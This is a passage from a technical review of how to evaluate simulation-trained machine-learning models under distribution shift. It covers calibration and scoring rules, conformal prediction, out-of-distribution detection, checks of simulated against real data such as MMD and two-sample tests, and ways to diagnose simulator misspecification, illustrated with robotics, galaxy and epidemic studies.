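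Third, a few extreme cases can dominate the average. Nagamine and colleagues applied a galaxy network to 201 simulations from their new code and found that it predicted two cosmological parameters no better than a constant would. When they averaged the squared standardized errors, they left out three simulations per parameter with values above 1,000, which would have added about 15 or more to each parameter's average. These three would have dominated the average, but the average without them omits the worst cases, as de Santi and colleagues' scores did. *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (2024) warns that such extremes make calibration statistics unreliable in general. One remedy is to also report the median of $z_i^2$, which is about 0.45 for correctly stated normal uncertainties and hardly changes if a few cases are extreme.

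### Expected calibration error

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its top class. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of correct predictions in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|.$$

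Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$. An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 10 percentage points on average. The score does not show which is higher, so researchers plot accuracy against confidence for each bin in a reliability diagram.

A model can have an ECE of zero without providing useful information in its confidence if it always reports its overall accuracy as its confidence (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*). Suppose a classifier labels all the easy images correctly but only 20% of the hard ones, and each kind makes up half the test set. If it reports 60% confidence for every image, its ECE is zero, but the user cannot tell which labels to doubt.

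The result can also depend on the choice of bins, especially in small test sets. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) therefore also reports the Brier score, which needs no bins.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule evaluates a whole predictive distribution against the answer that occurred. It is proper if no distribution has a better expected score than the true one, and strictly proper if every other distribution does worse. Three strictly proper rules are common, all with lower values better in this form:

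$$\text{log score} = -\log p(y_i \mid x_i),$$

$$\text{Brier score} = \sum_{c} \big(p(c \mid x_i) - \mathbf{1}[y_i = c]\big)^2,$$

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F_i(t) - \mathbf{1}[y_i \le t]\big)^2\, dt.$$

The Brier score sums over the classes $c$. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is for numerical answers, and in its formula $F_i(t)$ is the predicted probability that the answer is at most $t$. The CRPS has the same units as the answer, and for a single predicted number it equals the absolute error, as *ScoringBench* (2026) notes. Unlike the log score, it does not require a probability density.

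These rules give a worse score to a classifier that reports the same confidence for every image than to one that correctly reports higher confidence for easier images. The two-outcome form of the Brier score is $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the reported confidence and $y$ is 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it is not. It averages 0.24 for the classifier that always reports 60%, and would average 0.08 if the classifier reported 100% for easy images and 20% for hard ones.

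The next table compares three models that make the same predictions, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 2, but state different uncertainties.

| Stated standard deviation | Coverage of 68% interval | Coverage of 95% interval | Width of 95% interval | Mean squared standardized error | Interval score (95%) | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (half the truth) | 38% | 67% | 3.9 | 4 | 17.8 | 2.92 | 1.22 |
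| 2 (correct) | 68% | 95% | 7.8 | 1 | 9.4 | 2.11 | 1.13 |
| 4 (twice the truth) | 95% | over 99.9% | 15.7 | 0.25 | 15.7 | 2.43 | 1.31 |

The log score, CRPS and interval score are all proper, and all three favor the correct model in the table, but they rank the other two models differently. The log score ranks the overconfident model last, while CRPS ranks the underconfident one last. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) states that, in general, the ranking of imperfect forecasts depends on the scoring rule. Since no model is perfect under shift, the choice of rule matters. If overconfidence is the greater danger, the log score is more suitable than CRPS.

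The log score is sensitive to single cases. For a normal distribution, an error of ten stated standard deviations adds 50 to that case's log score, enough to raise the average over 100 cases by 0.5. CRPS, by contrast, can be too lenient. A model that claimed complete certainty would have an infinite log score here but a CRPS of only 1.60. The Brier score is similarly lenient with rare outcomes. If one event in a thousand is a signal, a classifier that gives every event zero probability of being a signal has an average Brier score of only about 0.001 in the two-outcome form.

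None of these rules has a fixed target value, because the best possible score depends on how noisy the answers are. They also mix accuracy with calibration, as Mucsányi and colleagues emphasize. If a model's errors double from 1 to 2 under shift and its stated uncertainty correctly doubles too, its log score worsens from 1.42 to 2.11 and its CRPS from 0.56 to 1.13, even though its stated uncertainty still matches its errors. Proper scores are therefore best for comparing models on the same cases. Checking whether the stated uncertainty kept up with the error also requires coverage or standardized errors.

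### Error against the share of cases answered

Many users do not need exact probabilities. They want to accept the predictions the model is sure of and treat the rest differently. To score this use, one ranks the cases by stated uncertainty and averages the loss $\ell_i$ over $A_c$, the share $c$ of cases with the lowest uncertainty:

$$R(c) = \frac{1}{|A_c|} \sum_{i \in A_c} \ell_i.$$

If the uncertainty is informative, the curve of error against the share of cases answered falls as the model leaves out its most uncertain cases. Valdenegro-Toro suggests comparing this curve with that of a random uncertainty estimate, which should be flat.

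The curve depends only on how the model ranks cases by uncertainty, so a badly overconfident model can have an ideal curve. A second problem is that a threshold set on simulations may accept a very different share of real cases, so the error on the accepted cases describes a different part of the task.

### Two rescue-robot models on real images

Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, encountered this second problem when they studied two vision models for search-and-rescue robots. Their data set contains 1,240 images of a disaster arena, some of them computer renderings and the rest photographs of a physical version of the same arena. The test sets had 52 renderings and 72 photographs.

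The first model, a brain-inspired classifier called BCPNN, assigns small square patches of an image to ground, grass, gravel or wood. Its accuracy fell from 60.4% on renderings to 58.1% on photographs, and its ECE rose from 0.385 to 0.403. Its accuracy was consistently below its confidence, so adding the ECE to the accuracy gives its average confidence, which was about 99% on renderings and 98% on photographs. The model was severely overconfident before any shift, and an ordinary test on held-back renderings was enough to reveal it. Its Brier score was 0.775 on renderings and 0.816 on photographs, both worse than the 0.75 it would have scored by giving each of the four terrain types a probability of 25%.

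It is less clear that the shift made the calibration worse. ECE rose by 0.018, and Argüello Ron and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of this increase by repeatedly resampling the test data. When they resampled individual patches, the 95% interval ran from 0.005 to 0.032. But patches from the same image are not independent. When they resampled whole images, the interval was wider, from −0.022 to 0.059, and included zero.

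The second model, YOLOv8m-seg, outlines regions of an image and labels the pixels inside them. Both of its scores were far better on real photographs than on simulated renderings, with ECE falling from 0.448 to 0.035 and accuracy rising from 54.0% to 98.5%.

However, the share of pixels it labeled fell from 6.0% to 1.0%. The model leaves a pixel unlabeled if its confidence is below a threshold, and unlabeled pixels count toward neither accuracy nor ECE. On the photographs, the few pixels it labeled had confidence close to 100%, and nearly all their labels were correct. The low ECE is accurate for those pixels but does not apply to the other 99% of the scene, where a robot would have no labels. Some of the unlabeled pixels presumably show nothing the model was trained to label, so it should not be expected to label every pixel. But both sets of images show the same arena, so such pixels cannot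 easily explain a sixfold drop.

Argüello Ron and colleagues then tried to recalibrate both models, using renderings held back for this purpose. One method was temperature scaling. Another was isotonic regression, which replaces each confidence with a value fitted to the observed accuracy, without reversing the order of the confidences for a class. They applied the fitted corrections unchanged to the photographs:

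| Model | Recalibration | ECE on renderings | ECE on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCPNN | None | 0.385 | 0.403 |
| BCPNN | Temperature scaling | 0.055 | 0.067 |
| BCPNN | Isotonic regression | 0.044 | 0.071 |
| YOLOv8m-seg | None | 0.448 | 0.035 |
| YOLOv8m-seg | Temperature scaling | 0.201 | 0.642 |
| YOLOv8m-seg | Isotonic regression | 0.301 | 0.248 |

BCPNN was overconfident by almost the same amount on both kinds of image, so a correction fitted to one also suited the other. YOLOv8m-seg got only 54% of the scored pixels right on the renderings, so the correction fitted to them lowered its confidence sharply. On the photographs, where 98.5% of its labels were correct, the same correction reduced its confidence to roughly a third. The ECE rose eighteenfold, although temperature scaling changed none of the labels. *When Active Learning Fails* (2025) found that recalibrating other models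 on familiar data could similarly worsen their uncertainty estimates for unfamiliar data.

Finally, they used conformal prediction to turn BCPNN's probabilities into sets of classes that should contain the right one with a chosen probability. The standard method and a version weighted for covariate shift both achieved 100% coverage at targets of 80, 90 and 95%, because they returned all five of the model's output classes (four terrain types and a background class) for every patch. The sets were therefore valid but useless for telling the classes apart.

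The standard method did the same on renderings, so the shift was not the cause. To score a patch, the method adds up the model's probabilities from the most likely class down to the true one. BCPNN puts nearly all its probability on one class, so the sum is almost 1 whether that class is right or wrong. Because 87% of the scores were practically 1, the cutoff also became 1 and excluded no classes. On the photographs, an adaptive method came within one percentage point of each target, and its sets averaged 4.2 classes at the 95% target and 2.5 at 80%. It adjusts after each prediction according to whether the set contained the true class, so it needs a stream of true labels, which few simulation-trained models have once deployed.

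The study covers one arena and few images, so its exact figures may not apply to other robots. But the problem with YOLOv8m-seg's scores can affect any model that makes no prediction for some inputs.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different test

Many papers evaluate uncertainty by how well it distinguishes out-of-distribution inputs from familiar ones. The usual score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). If $u(x)$ is the stated uncertainty, it equals

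$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(u(x_{\text{unfamiliar}}) > u(x_{\text{familiar}})\big)$$

for one randomly chosen input of each kind, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The true answers do not appear in this formula, so it contains no information about the size of the errors.

A model can therefore pass either test and fail the other. Suppose its stated standard deviation is 1.0 for every simulated case and 1.1 for every shifted one, while its typical error rises from 1 to 3. The AUROC is a perfect 1, but the mean squared standardized error on the shifted cases is 7.4. In case 1 of the worked example, the exact posterior has the same spread for familiar and unusual inputs, so its AUROC is 0.5, but its intervals have the correct coverage.

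*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a classifier's uncertainty is about which of its known classes is right, not about whether the input comes from the training distribution. For example, a classifier is justifiably unsure how to label a familiar photograph that shows several objects. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty to separate such photographs from images of unknown classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. They also tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, the classifiers also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images.

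Improving a model's ability to detect unfamiliar inputs can make its predictions worse. Li and colleagues trained one network to be uncertain about a collection of unrelated images. It became better at detecting most kinds of unfamiliar images, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones dropped by more than 10%. A harmless difference in image noise between simulations and real observations should ideally leave a simulation-trained model's prediction and uncertainty unchanged, but a good detector would flag it.

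A model cannot always be calibrated on unfamiliar inputs. If a cat-and-dog classifier receives a photograph of an airplane, both labels are wrong, so only zero confidence would be calibrated. But its two probabilities must sum to 1, so its confidence in the likelier label is at least 50%. Developers need a separate detector to identify such inputs. When the true answer is among those the model can give, as with most physical parameters, they can and should measure calibration directly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends evaluating detection, uncertainty and prediction together.

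### A minimum set of scores

The following scores compensate for one another's weaknesses, and developers can calculate all of them from the same list of test cases.

| Purpose | For numerical answers | For classes | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Root-mean-square error | Share of correct labels | Errors that grow under shift |
| Calibration | Coverage at 68% and 95%, and the mean and mean square of the standardized errors | ECE with a reliability diagram | Uncertainty that does not match the error |
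| Sharpness | Average interval width | Average size of prediction sets, if the model returns them | Valid intervals or sets that are too large to use |
| Whole distribution | Log score or CRPS | Log score or Brier score | Uncertainty that is right on average but uninformative |
| Selection | Error against share answered, and the share answered at the threshold in use | The same | Good scores on a shrinking subset |

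Developers should report these scores for held-back simulations as well as for each shifted test set. Roschewitz and colleagues found in eight image classification tasks that improving calibration under shift often worsened it on the original distribution. Developers should also report a margin of error for each score, computed by resampling independent units such as whole images or whole simulations, and the number of any cases left out.

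## Checking whether the real observations resemble the simulations

The scores in the previous section all require true answers, which most real observations lack. Developers can still compare the real observations with the simulated ones, that is, $p_{\text{real}}(x)$ with $p_{\text{train}}(x)$. The simplest way is a prior predictive check, which Deistler and colleagues recommend before any training. The developer draws parameters from the prior, runs the simulator on each draw, and checks by eye or with a statistic whether the results cover the real data. In the ball throw, a histogram of simulated distances would expose the backwards throw. Images and long time series have too many values for this, so developers reduce the comparison to a single score.

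### Training a classifier to tell simulated from real

One score is the accuracy of a classifier that tries to distinguish the two kinds of data. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure:

1. Take equal numbers of simulated and real observations and label each with its origin.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a test part.
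3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the origin.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Compare this accuracy with what guessing would achieve.

If the two distributions are the same, the classifier's accuracy on $n$ test cases is approximately normal, with mean 50% and standard deviation $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. With 200 test cases the standard deviation is 3.5 percentage points, so an accuracy above 55.8% would occur by chance 5% of the time. The 50% mean assumes equal numbers of simulations and real observations. With 1,000 simulations and 25 real observations, a classifier that always answered "simulated" would be right 97.6% of the time.

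The developer does not need to know beforehand which features differ, because the classifier learns them. Its outputs also show which real observations are easiest to distinguish from simulations. In one of Lopez-Paz and Oquab's experiments, the neural-network version of the test detected the difference between conference papers on different topics in essentially every trial, using test sets of 138 to 394 papers.

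However, Rosenblatt, Benjamini and Gilron (2016), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, found in simulations that tests based on accuracy detect differences less often than standard multivariate tests. The possible causes they examine include inefficient use of the data and the fact that accuracy only counts right and wrong answers. Suppose 25 real values are shifted by one standard deviation from 25 simulated ones. Even the best possible classifier is right only 69% of the time. With that accuracy and half of the 50 values used for training, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula gives about a 61% chance of detecting the shift. Comparing the two averages would detect it 94% of the time. A classifier is therefore most useful when the data are complex and nobody knows which statistic to compare.

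### Distance and density scores

A classifier test needs a collection of real observations. To judge a single one, a developer can measure its distance from the simulations. The Mahalanobis distance uses the simulations' mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $S$:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top S^{-1} (x-\mu)}.$$

For a single measurement, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the simulated mean. For several, it also takes their correlations into account. Suppose two simulated measurements have a correlation of 0.9. An observation 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in both has a distance of 1.5. If one measurement is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and the other is 1.5 below, the distance is 6.7, although neither value is unusual by itself.

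*Quantifying Distribution Shifts and Uncertainties for Enhanced Model Robustness in Machine Learning* (Flovik, 2024) tested this distance on a network that predicts a gas's pressure from its temperature, volume and amount. The training and test data followed the same gas law, so the shift was purely a covariate shift. Errors were generally low below a cutoff set at the 95th percentile of the training distances, and they rose beyond it. The distance tracked the error more closely than the network's dropout-based uncertainty estimate did.

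A test on the distance can miss a single strange value when there are many measurements. If one measurement is off by five standard deviations, a test at the 5% significance level detects the problem 99.9% of the time when it is the only measurement, about half the time when it is one of 100 independent measurements, and about 14% of the time when it is one of 1,000.

The Mahalanobis distance also treats the simulations as one elliptical cloud. A density estimator, such as a neural network trained to output $p_{\text{train}}(x)$, can represent curved or separate clusters, and it flags a real observation whose density is very low. However, Aldomà and colleagues cite evidence that density models do not always rank unfamiliar images below familiar ones, partly because simpler images tend to score higher. As remedies, they describe comparing the density with that of a second, "background" model,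 or estimating the density of learned features instead of pixels.

An observation can also have a high density and still be unlike the simulations. For example, draws of 100 independent standard normal values almost always lie about 10 from the center, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. An observation of 100 zeros has the highest possible density, yet no simulation would look like it. It therefore makes sense to flag unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones.

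### Maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two whole collections without training a classifier or estimating a density. It requires a kernel $k$, such as the RBF kernel from the discussion of Gaussian processes, which is 1 for identical observations and approaches 0 for distant ones. Write $r$ and $r'$ for two independent real observations and $s$ and $s'$ for two independent simulated ones. Then

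$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(r, r')] + \mathbb{E}[k(s, s')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(r, s)].$$

The first term is the average similarity between two real observations, the second is the average similarity between two simulated ones, and the third is minus twice the average similarity between a real and a simulated observation. If the distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. With a suitable kernel, such as the RBF kernel, the result is zero only when the distributions are the same.

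For example, the simulations might follow a standard normal distribution, and the real observations the same distribution with a mean of 1 instead of 0. With a length scale of 1, the average similarity is 0.577 within each collection and 0.489 between them, so the squared MMD is about 0.18. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) gives an equivalent definition that explains the name. The MMD is the largest difference between a function's average over one distribution and its average over the other, among all functions in a class determined by the kernel.

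If the length scale is very large, the MMD responds to almost nothing except a difference in means. If it is very small, hardly any two observations count as similar, and the estimate is mostly noise. *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) describes the median distance between all pairs of observations as a common choice. Schmitt and colleagues added up kernels with several length scales and got essentially the same results with a different family of kernels.

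To estimate the MMD from data, one replaces each expectation with an average over pairs. The usual unbiased estimate leaves out pairs that match an observation with itself, as *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) explains. But a single real observation forms no other pair, so Schmitt and colleagues keep the self-pairs. This makes the score positive even when the data come from the training simulator. In their epidemic experiment, such data had scores (square roots of the squared MMD) of 3.70 for one time series, 2.61 for two and 1.66 for five. The score falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ series, so the same value can be normal for one series and suspiciously high for five.

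### Setting the alarm threshold

Developers can find out which scores are normal by simulation. The procedure works for any of the scores above:

1. Set aside a large reference set of simulations.
2. Draw $N$ fresh simulations, where $N$ is the number of real observations.
3. Compute their score against the reference set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for instance 1,000.
5. Use the 95th percentile of these scores as the threshold.
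6. Compute the score of the real observations and raise an alarm if it exceeds the threshold.

If the real data follow the same distribution as the simulations, this gives a false alarm 5% of the time. A lower percentile detects more mismatches but produces more false alarms.

The fresh simulations in step 2 must have the same structure as the real data. In the worked example, if the 25 real values were repeated readings of one object, they would share one value of $t$, so their average would vary much more than the average of readings from 25 separate objects. If the threshold for the average were calculated for separate objects, it would give a false alarm 59% of the time, even with a perfect simulator.

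How often the test detects a real mismatch is its power, which depends heavily on $N$. The simplest case is a two-sided 5% test of whether the real average equals the simulated one. If the true shift is $\delta$ standard deviations and the simulated distribution is known exactly, the power is

$$\Phi(\delta\sqrt{N} - 1.96) + \Phi(-\delta\sqrt{N} - 1.96),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

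| Real observations | Shift of 0.5 standard deviations | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 17% | 52% |
| 5 | 20% | 61% | 99% |
| 10 | 35% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 25 | 71% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With one observation, the test misses a shift of one standard deviation 83% of the time. This seriously limits the test in cosmology, where there may be only one real data set, as in the galaxy surveys that *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) considers.

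Very large samples cause the opposite problem. Since no simulator is perfect, a sensitive test will detect a difference once there are enough real observations. With 100,000 observations, the test above detects a shift of a hundredth of a standard deviation 89% of the time. An error that small would rarely matter, so developers with large samples should also check how large the difference is.

### Shaping the summaries so that outliers show

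Comparing raw data is difficult when each observation contains thousands of values. Neural posterior estimation often uses a summary network $h$, which compresses an observation into a few numbers before a second network turns them into a posterior. Schmitt and colleagues run their check on these learned summary statistics. Ordinary training could arrange the summaries in any shape, so they add a term to the loss:

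$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(\theta \mid h(x))\big] + \gamma\,\text{MMD}^2\big[p(h(x)),\, N(0, I)\big].$$

The first term is the usual loss. The second, with weight $\gamma$, penalizes the summaries of simulated data for departing from a standard normal distribution. After training, these summaries form a round cloud of known size, and the summaries of real observations that the simulator cannot produce will often fall outside it. Training requires no real data. In the experiments, the extra term did not make the posteriors noticeably worse when the simulator was correct.

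The first experiment again estimated two means from 100 data points. With two summaries, the MMD detected a wrong prior but missed two errors in the simulator (a wrong variance and contaminating noise). It detected all three problems when four summaries were used.

Two summaries are enough to estimate two means, since the network only has to pass on the two averages. But these averages contain almost no information about the variance of individual points. If that variance doubles from 1 to 2, the variance of an average over simulated data sets rises only from 1.01 to 1.02. An appendix to the paper gives an even clearer case, in which the simulator draws two measurements with variance 2 each, while the real ones have variances of 1 and 3. The average has the same distribution in both cases, so a network that keeps only the average cannot reveal the mismatch, however much data there is.

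The next experiment used the tumor-cell simulator that leaves out necrosis. Its four summaries were chosen by hand: the number of cancer cells, the number of surrounding cells, and the average and maximum distance from a surrounding cell to the nearest cancer cell. A small network transformed them to follow a normal distribution. The MMD rose with the amount of necrosis, and at a necrosis rate of 75% the test's power was practically 100%.

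For reaction times, Schmitt and colleagues also checked the posteriors. They simulated 100 uncontaminated data sets and then replaced 10% of the responses with fast guesses, slow responses, or an equal mix of both. For each data set, they compared the network's posterior with one from a reference sampler, which uses the model's equations instead of a trained network. The table gives the median disagreement between the two posteriors and the mismatch in the summaries, both measured by MMD.

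| Responses | Network against reference sampler | Summaries against clean simulations |
|---|---|---|
| No contamination | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 10% slow | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| 5% fast and 5% slow | 1.90 | 2.33 |
| 10% fast | 2.66 | 2.68 |

The network agreed well with the sampler on clean data but differed from it on contaminated data, most of all when the contamination was fast guesses. Ranking the four cases by the mismatch in their summaries gives the same order, so Schmitt and colleagues regard the mismatch as a proxy for the posterior's error. That error includes only the network's failure to compute the simulator's own posterior, because the reference sampler also assumes that no responses are contaminated. If the simulator is wrong, the sampler's answer can be wrong too, and the table does not measure by how much.

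The last of the scientific applications was a model of the early COVID-19 epidemic in Germany. Schmitt and colleagues built three deliberately incomplete versions, which lacked government interventions, the reporting process, or a stage of the disease in which people are carriers. They then tested whether data from these versions would raise an alarm. With one time series, the power was 99.8%, 78.9% and 63.1% respectively. With five series, it was close to 100% for all three. (These series were simulated, although the paper describes the result as showing that five real data sets suffice.)

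Germany's actual case numbers from March 1 to April 21, 2020, a single series, scored well below the threshold, and Schmitt and colleagues conclude that the simulator is well specified for this period. This conclusion seems too strong. By their own figures, the test would miss a single series generated without the carrier stage 37% of the time, and the three versions cover only a few of the ways an epidemic model can be wrong.

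### Detecting a mismatch or being unharmed by it

In the experiment with two means, the network with two summaries did not detect the wrong variance or the noise, but these errors barely affected its posteriors. The network with four summaries detected both, but its posteriors became less accurate, probably because the extra summaries pass unusual features of the data to the second network, which was not trained on such features.

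Schmitt and colleagues suggest that there may be a trade-off, in which developers should use many summaries if they mainly want to find faults in the simulator and few if they want inference that tolerates faults. The epidemic network used 192 summaries, but 40 combinations of them accounted for 95% of the variation, so a shorter list might have made the network less fragile.

Developers may be able to avoid choosing between few and many summaries by training two networks on the same simulations, one with few summaries to estimate the posterior and one with many to run the check. An alarm would then be harder to interpret, because it could come from a feature that the first network ignores.

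### Simulated and observed galaxy images

Eisert, Bottrell and colleagues (2026) used a check of this kind on real data at large scale in *ERGO-ML*. They inferred the merger histories of galaxies, including the share of a galaxy's stars that formed in other galaxies, from images taken by the Hyper Suprime-Cam on the Subaru telescope. Their training images came from two IllustrisTNG simulations, TNG50 and TNG100, with realistic dust, noise and background sky added.

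To compare images, they trained a network without labels on simulated and observed galaxies together. It learned to recognize altered copies of the same image, and in doing so to represent every image by 256 numbers. They then calculated an out-of-domain score for each simulated galaxy:

1. Measure the distance from the galaxy to its eighth-nearest neighbor among the observed galaxies.
2. Do the same for the observed galaxies among themselves and take the 95th percentile.
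3. Divide the first distance by the second.

A score above 1 means a simulated galaxy is farther from the observed ones than 95% of them are from each other. Eisert and colleagues scored observed galaxies against the simulated ones in the same way and removed those that scored above 1.2. They call this cutoff somewhat arbitrary but report that reasonable changes to it did not affect the results.

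| Images | Before the cut | After the cut | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 100,946 | 63,403 | 37% |
| TNG100 | 81,901 | 50,174 | 39% |
| TNG50 | 14,947 | 10,834 | 28% |

The cut removed large shares of the galaxies, even though they had already been matched in distance, brightness and apparent size. Eisert and colleagues excluded all the galaxies simulated with SIMBA because they differed so much from the observed ones. The public catalog covers more than 750,000 real galaxies, so most of them are not among the 63,403 that passed both the matching and the cut.

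It is less clear whether the score predicts errors. Eisert and colleagues applied their network to images from EAGLE, a third simulation project with different physics, where the true histories are known. The network was about as accurate on EAGLE as on IllustrisTNG, and its accuracy did not depend significantly on the score, even though some scores were above 1.2. They take this as evidence that the network is robust, but it also means that the cut may have discarded many galaxies whose histories the network would have inferred accurately. The true histories of SIMBA's galaxies are also known, so testing the network on them could have shown whether errors grow at very high scores.

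Eisert and colleagues also note that nearest-neighbor distances in so many dimensions respond only to very strong changes in density, and that two galaxies that look identical may be physically different. For galaxies in the middle of the mass range, the inferred share of stars that formed outside the galaxy was 10 to 15 percentage points lower than in the simulations. An earlier analysis of different observations, also trained on IllustrisTNG, found higher shares than in the simulation. The disagreement may arise because the two samples contain different galaxies, but the out-of-domain score cannot determine whether it does.

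### Two errors of interpretation

Real observations can differ from the simulations without making the answers wrong. In case 1 of the worked example, the exact posterior is right, but a 5% test flags every observation because all of them are above 4 and the threshold is 2.77.

The worked example also showed that a larger distance need not mean a larger error, and the same can happen with trained networks. In another experiment, Schmitt and colleagues trained a network to infer the style of handwritten digits from 0 to 4, described by 20 numbers, and then gave it other digits. The score rose from 0.02 to between 3.5 and 5.7, and the error rose from 0.11 to between 0.75 and 0.99, so the higher score correctly indicated a larger error. But among the new digits, 9 had the highest score and the smallest error. In a version where the network also received the digit's identity, extreme styles of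 familiar digits scored 0.17 and had an error of 0.90, while the digit 9 scored 2.47 and had an error of 0.69.

The other error is to take matching inputs as evidence that the learned relation is right. In case 4, for example, the check would raise alarms only at its usual false-alarm rate of 5%. Flovik trained another network on an ideal gas and applied it to xenon, keeping the same distributions of temperature, volume and amount. The network's average percentage error was seven times as large on xenon as on the ideal gas.

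An alarm is a reason to investigate, because the score alone does not identify the cause. If there is no alarm, the developer should report the test's power to detect specific mismatches, as Schmitt and colleagues did for their three incomplete epidemic models.

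## Telling covariate shift from missing domain knowledge

When a model fails a test or a check flags a problem, the developer needs to know whether the network had too few relevant examples, which more simulations can fix, or whether the simulator is wrong. The two problems can look the same and often occur together.

Write $\hat y(x)$ for the network's estimate, $y_{\text{sim}}(x)$ for the exact estimate under the simulator and its prior, and $y_{\text{real}}(x)$ for the correct one. The network's error has two parts:

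$$\hat y - y_{\text{real}} = \underbrace{(\hat y - y_{\text{sim}})}_{\text{network's error}} + \underbrace{(y_{\text{sim}} - y_{\text{real}})}_{\text{simulator's error}}.$$

Covariate shift affects only the first part. Missing domain knowledge causes the second part and often adds to the first, because the missing process can move observations into regions that the simulations don't cover. Thiele points out that developers can often reduce one part by accepting an increase in the other, since more accurate simulators tend to be slower and so produce fewer training examples.

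*Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) separates the network's error inside the simulator's range, which depends on how many simulations lie near the observation, from its extrapolation error outside that range. The paper's mathematical bound limits only the error inside the range.

### Five steps and their predictions

The table lists five comparisons and the result to expect from each cause.

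| Step | Needs true answers? | If only the inputs shifted | If the simulator lacks a process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Score only cases inside the simulated range | Yes | The error returns to its usual level | The error stays high |
| 2. Hold the suspected input fixed | Usually | Other differences hardly affect the error | The error still varies with the missing process |
| 3. Compare the network with a slower exact method | No | They disagree | They agree where simulations are plentiful, and both are wrong |
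| 4. Run a posterior predictive check | No | The exact posterior usually passes, even if the network's fails | Both posteriors may fail |
| 5. Compare rival simulators | No | A wider parameter range improves the fit | New physics improves the fit |

In steps 1 and 3, a changed population of parameters gives the same results as a missing physical process, because the network and the exact method both use the old prior. A developer who gets those results should therefore check the prior as well as the physics.

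### Scoring cases inside the simulated range

With many inputs, it is not obvious which cases count as inside the range. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, train a classifier to distinguish training inputs from deployment inputs. They treat the inputs that it cannot confidently classify as common to both. In the notation used here, their shared distribution is

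$$s(x) \propto \frac{p_{\text{train}}(x)\,p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x) + p_{\text{real}}(x)}.$$

Let $R_{\text{train}}(x)$ and $R_{\text{real}}(x)$ be the model's average loss at input $x$ in training and in deployment. The rise in the average loss then splits into three terms:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s[R_{\text{train}}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[R_{\text{train}}]}_{\text{more hard but familiar inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s[R_{\text{real}} - R_{\text{train}}]}_{\text{changed relation}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[R_{\text{real}}] - \mathbb{E}_s[R_{\text{real}}]}_{\text{rare or new inputs}}.$$

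For example, suppose 90% of simulated inputs are easy, with a loss of 1, and 10% are hard, with a loss of 3. Only 30% of real inputs are easy. The average loss is 1.2 on simulations and 2.4 on real data. This rise could come from the larger share of hard inputs alone, or the loss could have changed to 2.4 for both kinds. The shared distribution is 72% easy, which gives:

| Real losses (easy, hard) | Hard but familiar inputs | Changed relation | Rare or new inputs | Total rise |
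|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3, as in the simulations | 0.36 | 0 | 0.84 | 1.2 |
| 2.4 and 2.4 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0 | 1.2 |

Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data with shifts they constructed. A model that predicted employment without knowing people's education was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The method attributed much of the drop to a change in the relation between the inputs and employment. Adding education to the inputs and retraining on West Virginia raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. They trained another model only on people aged 25 or younger. The method correctly attributed most of its drop to unfamiliar inputs, and training on more people of all ages raised its accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%.

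The method needs some labeled deployment data, though less than training a new model would take. It compares losses, not the relation between inputs and labels, so it misses any change in that relation if the average loss stays the same. If the real and simulated inputs barely overlap, the result depends on a handful of cases.

The diagnosis also depends on which features the developer compares. Cai and colleagues examined a satellite-image classifier whose training had made the internal features of older and newer images hard to tell apart. Compared with an ordinary network, less of its loss came from shifted features, but much more came from a changed relation between features and labels. It was no more accurate on the newer images.

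### Holding the suspected input fixed

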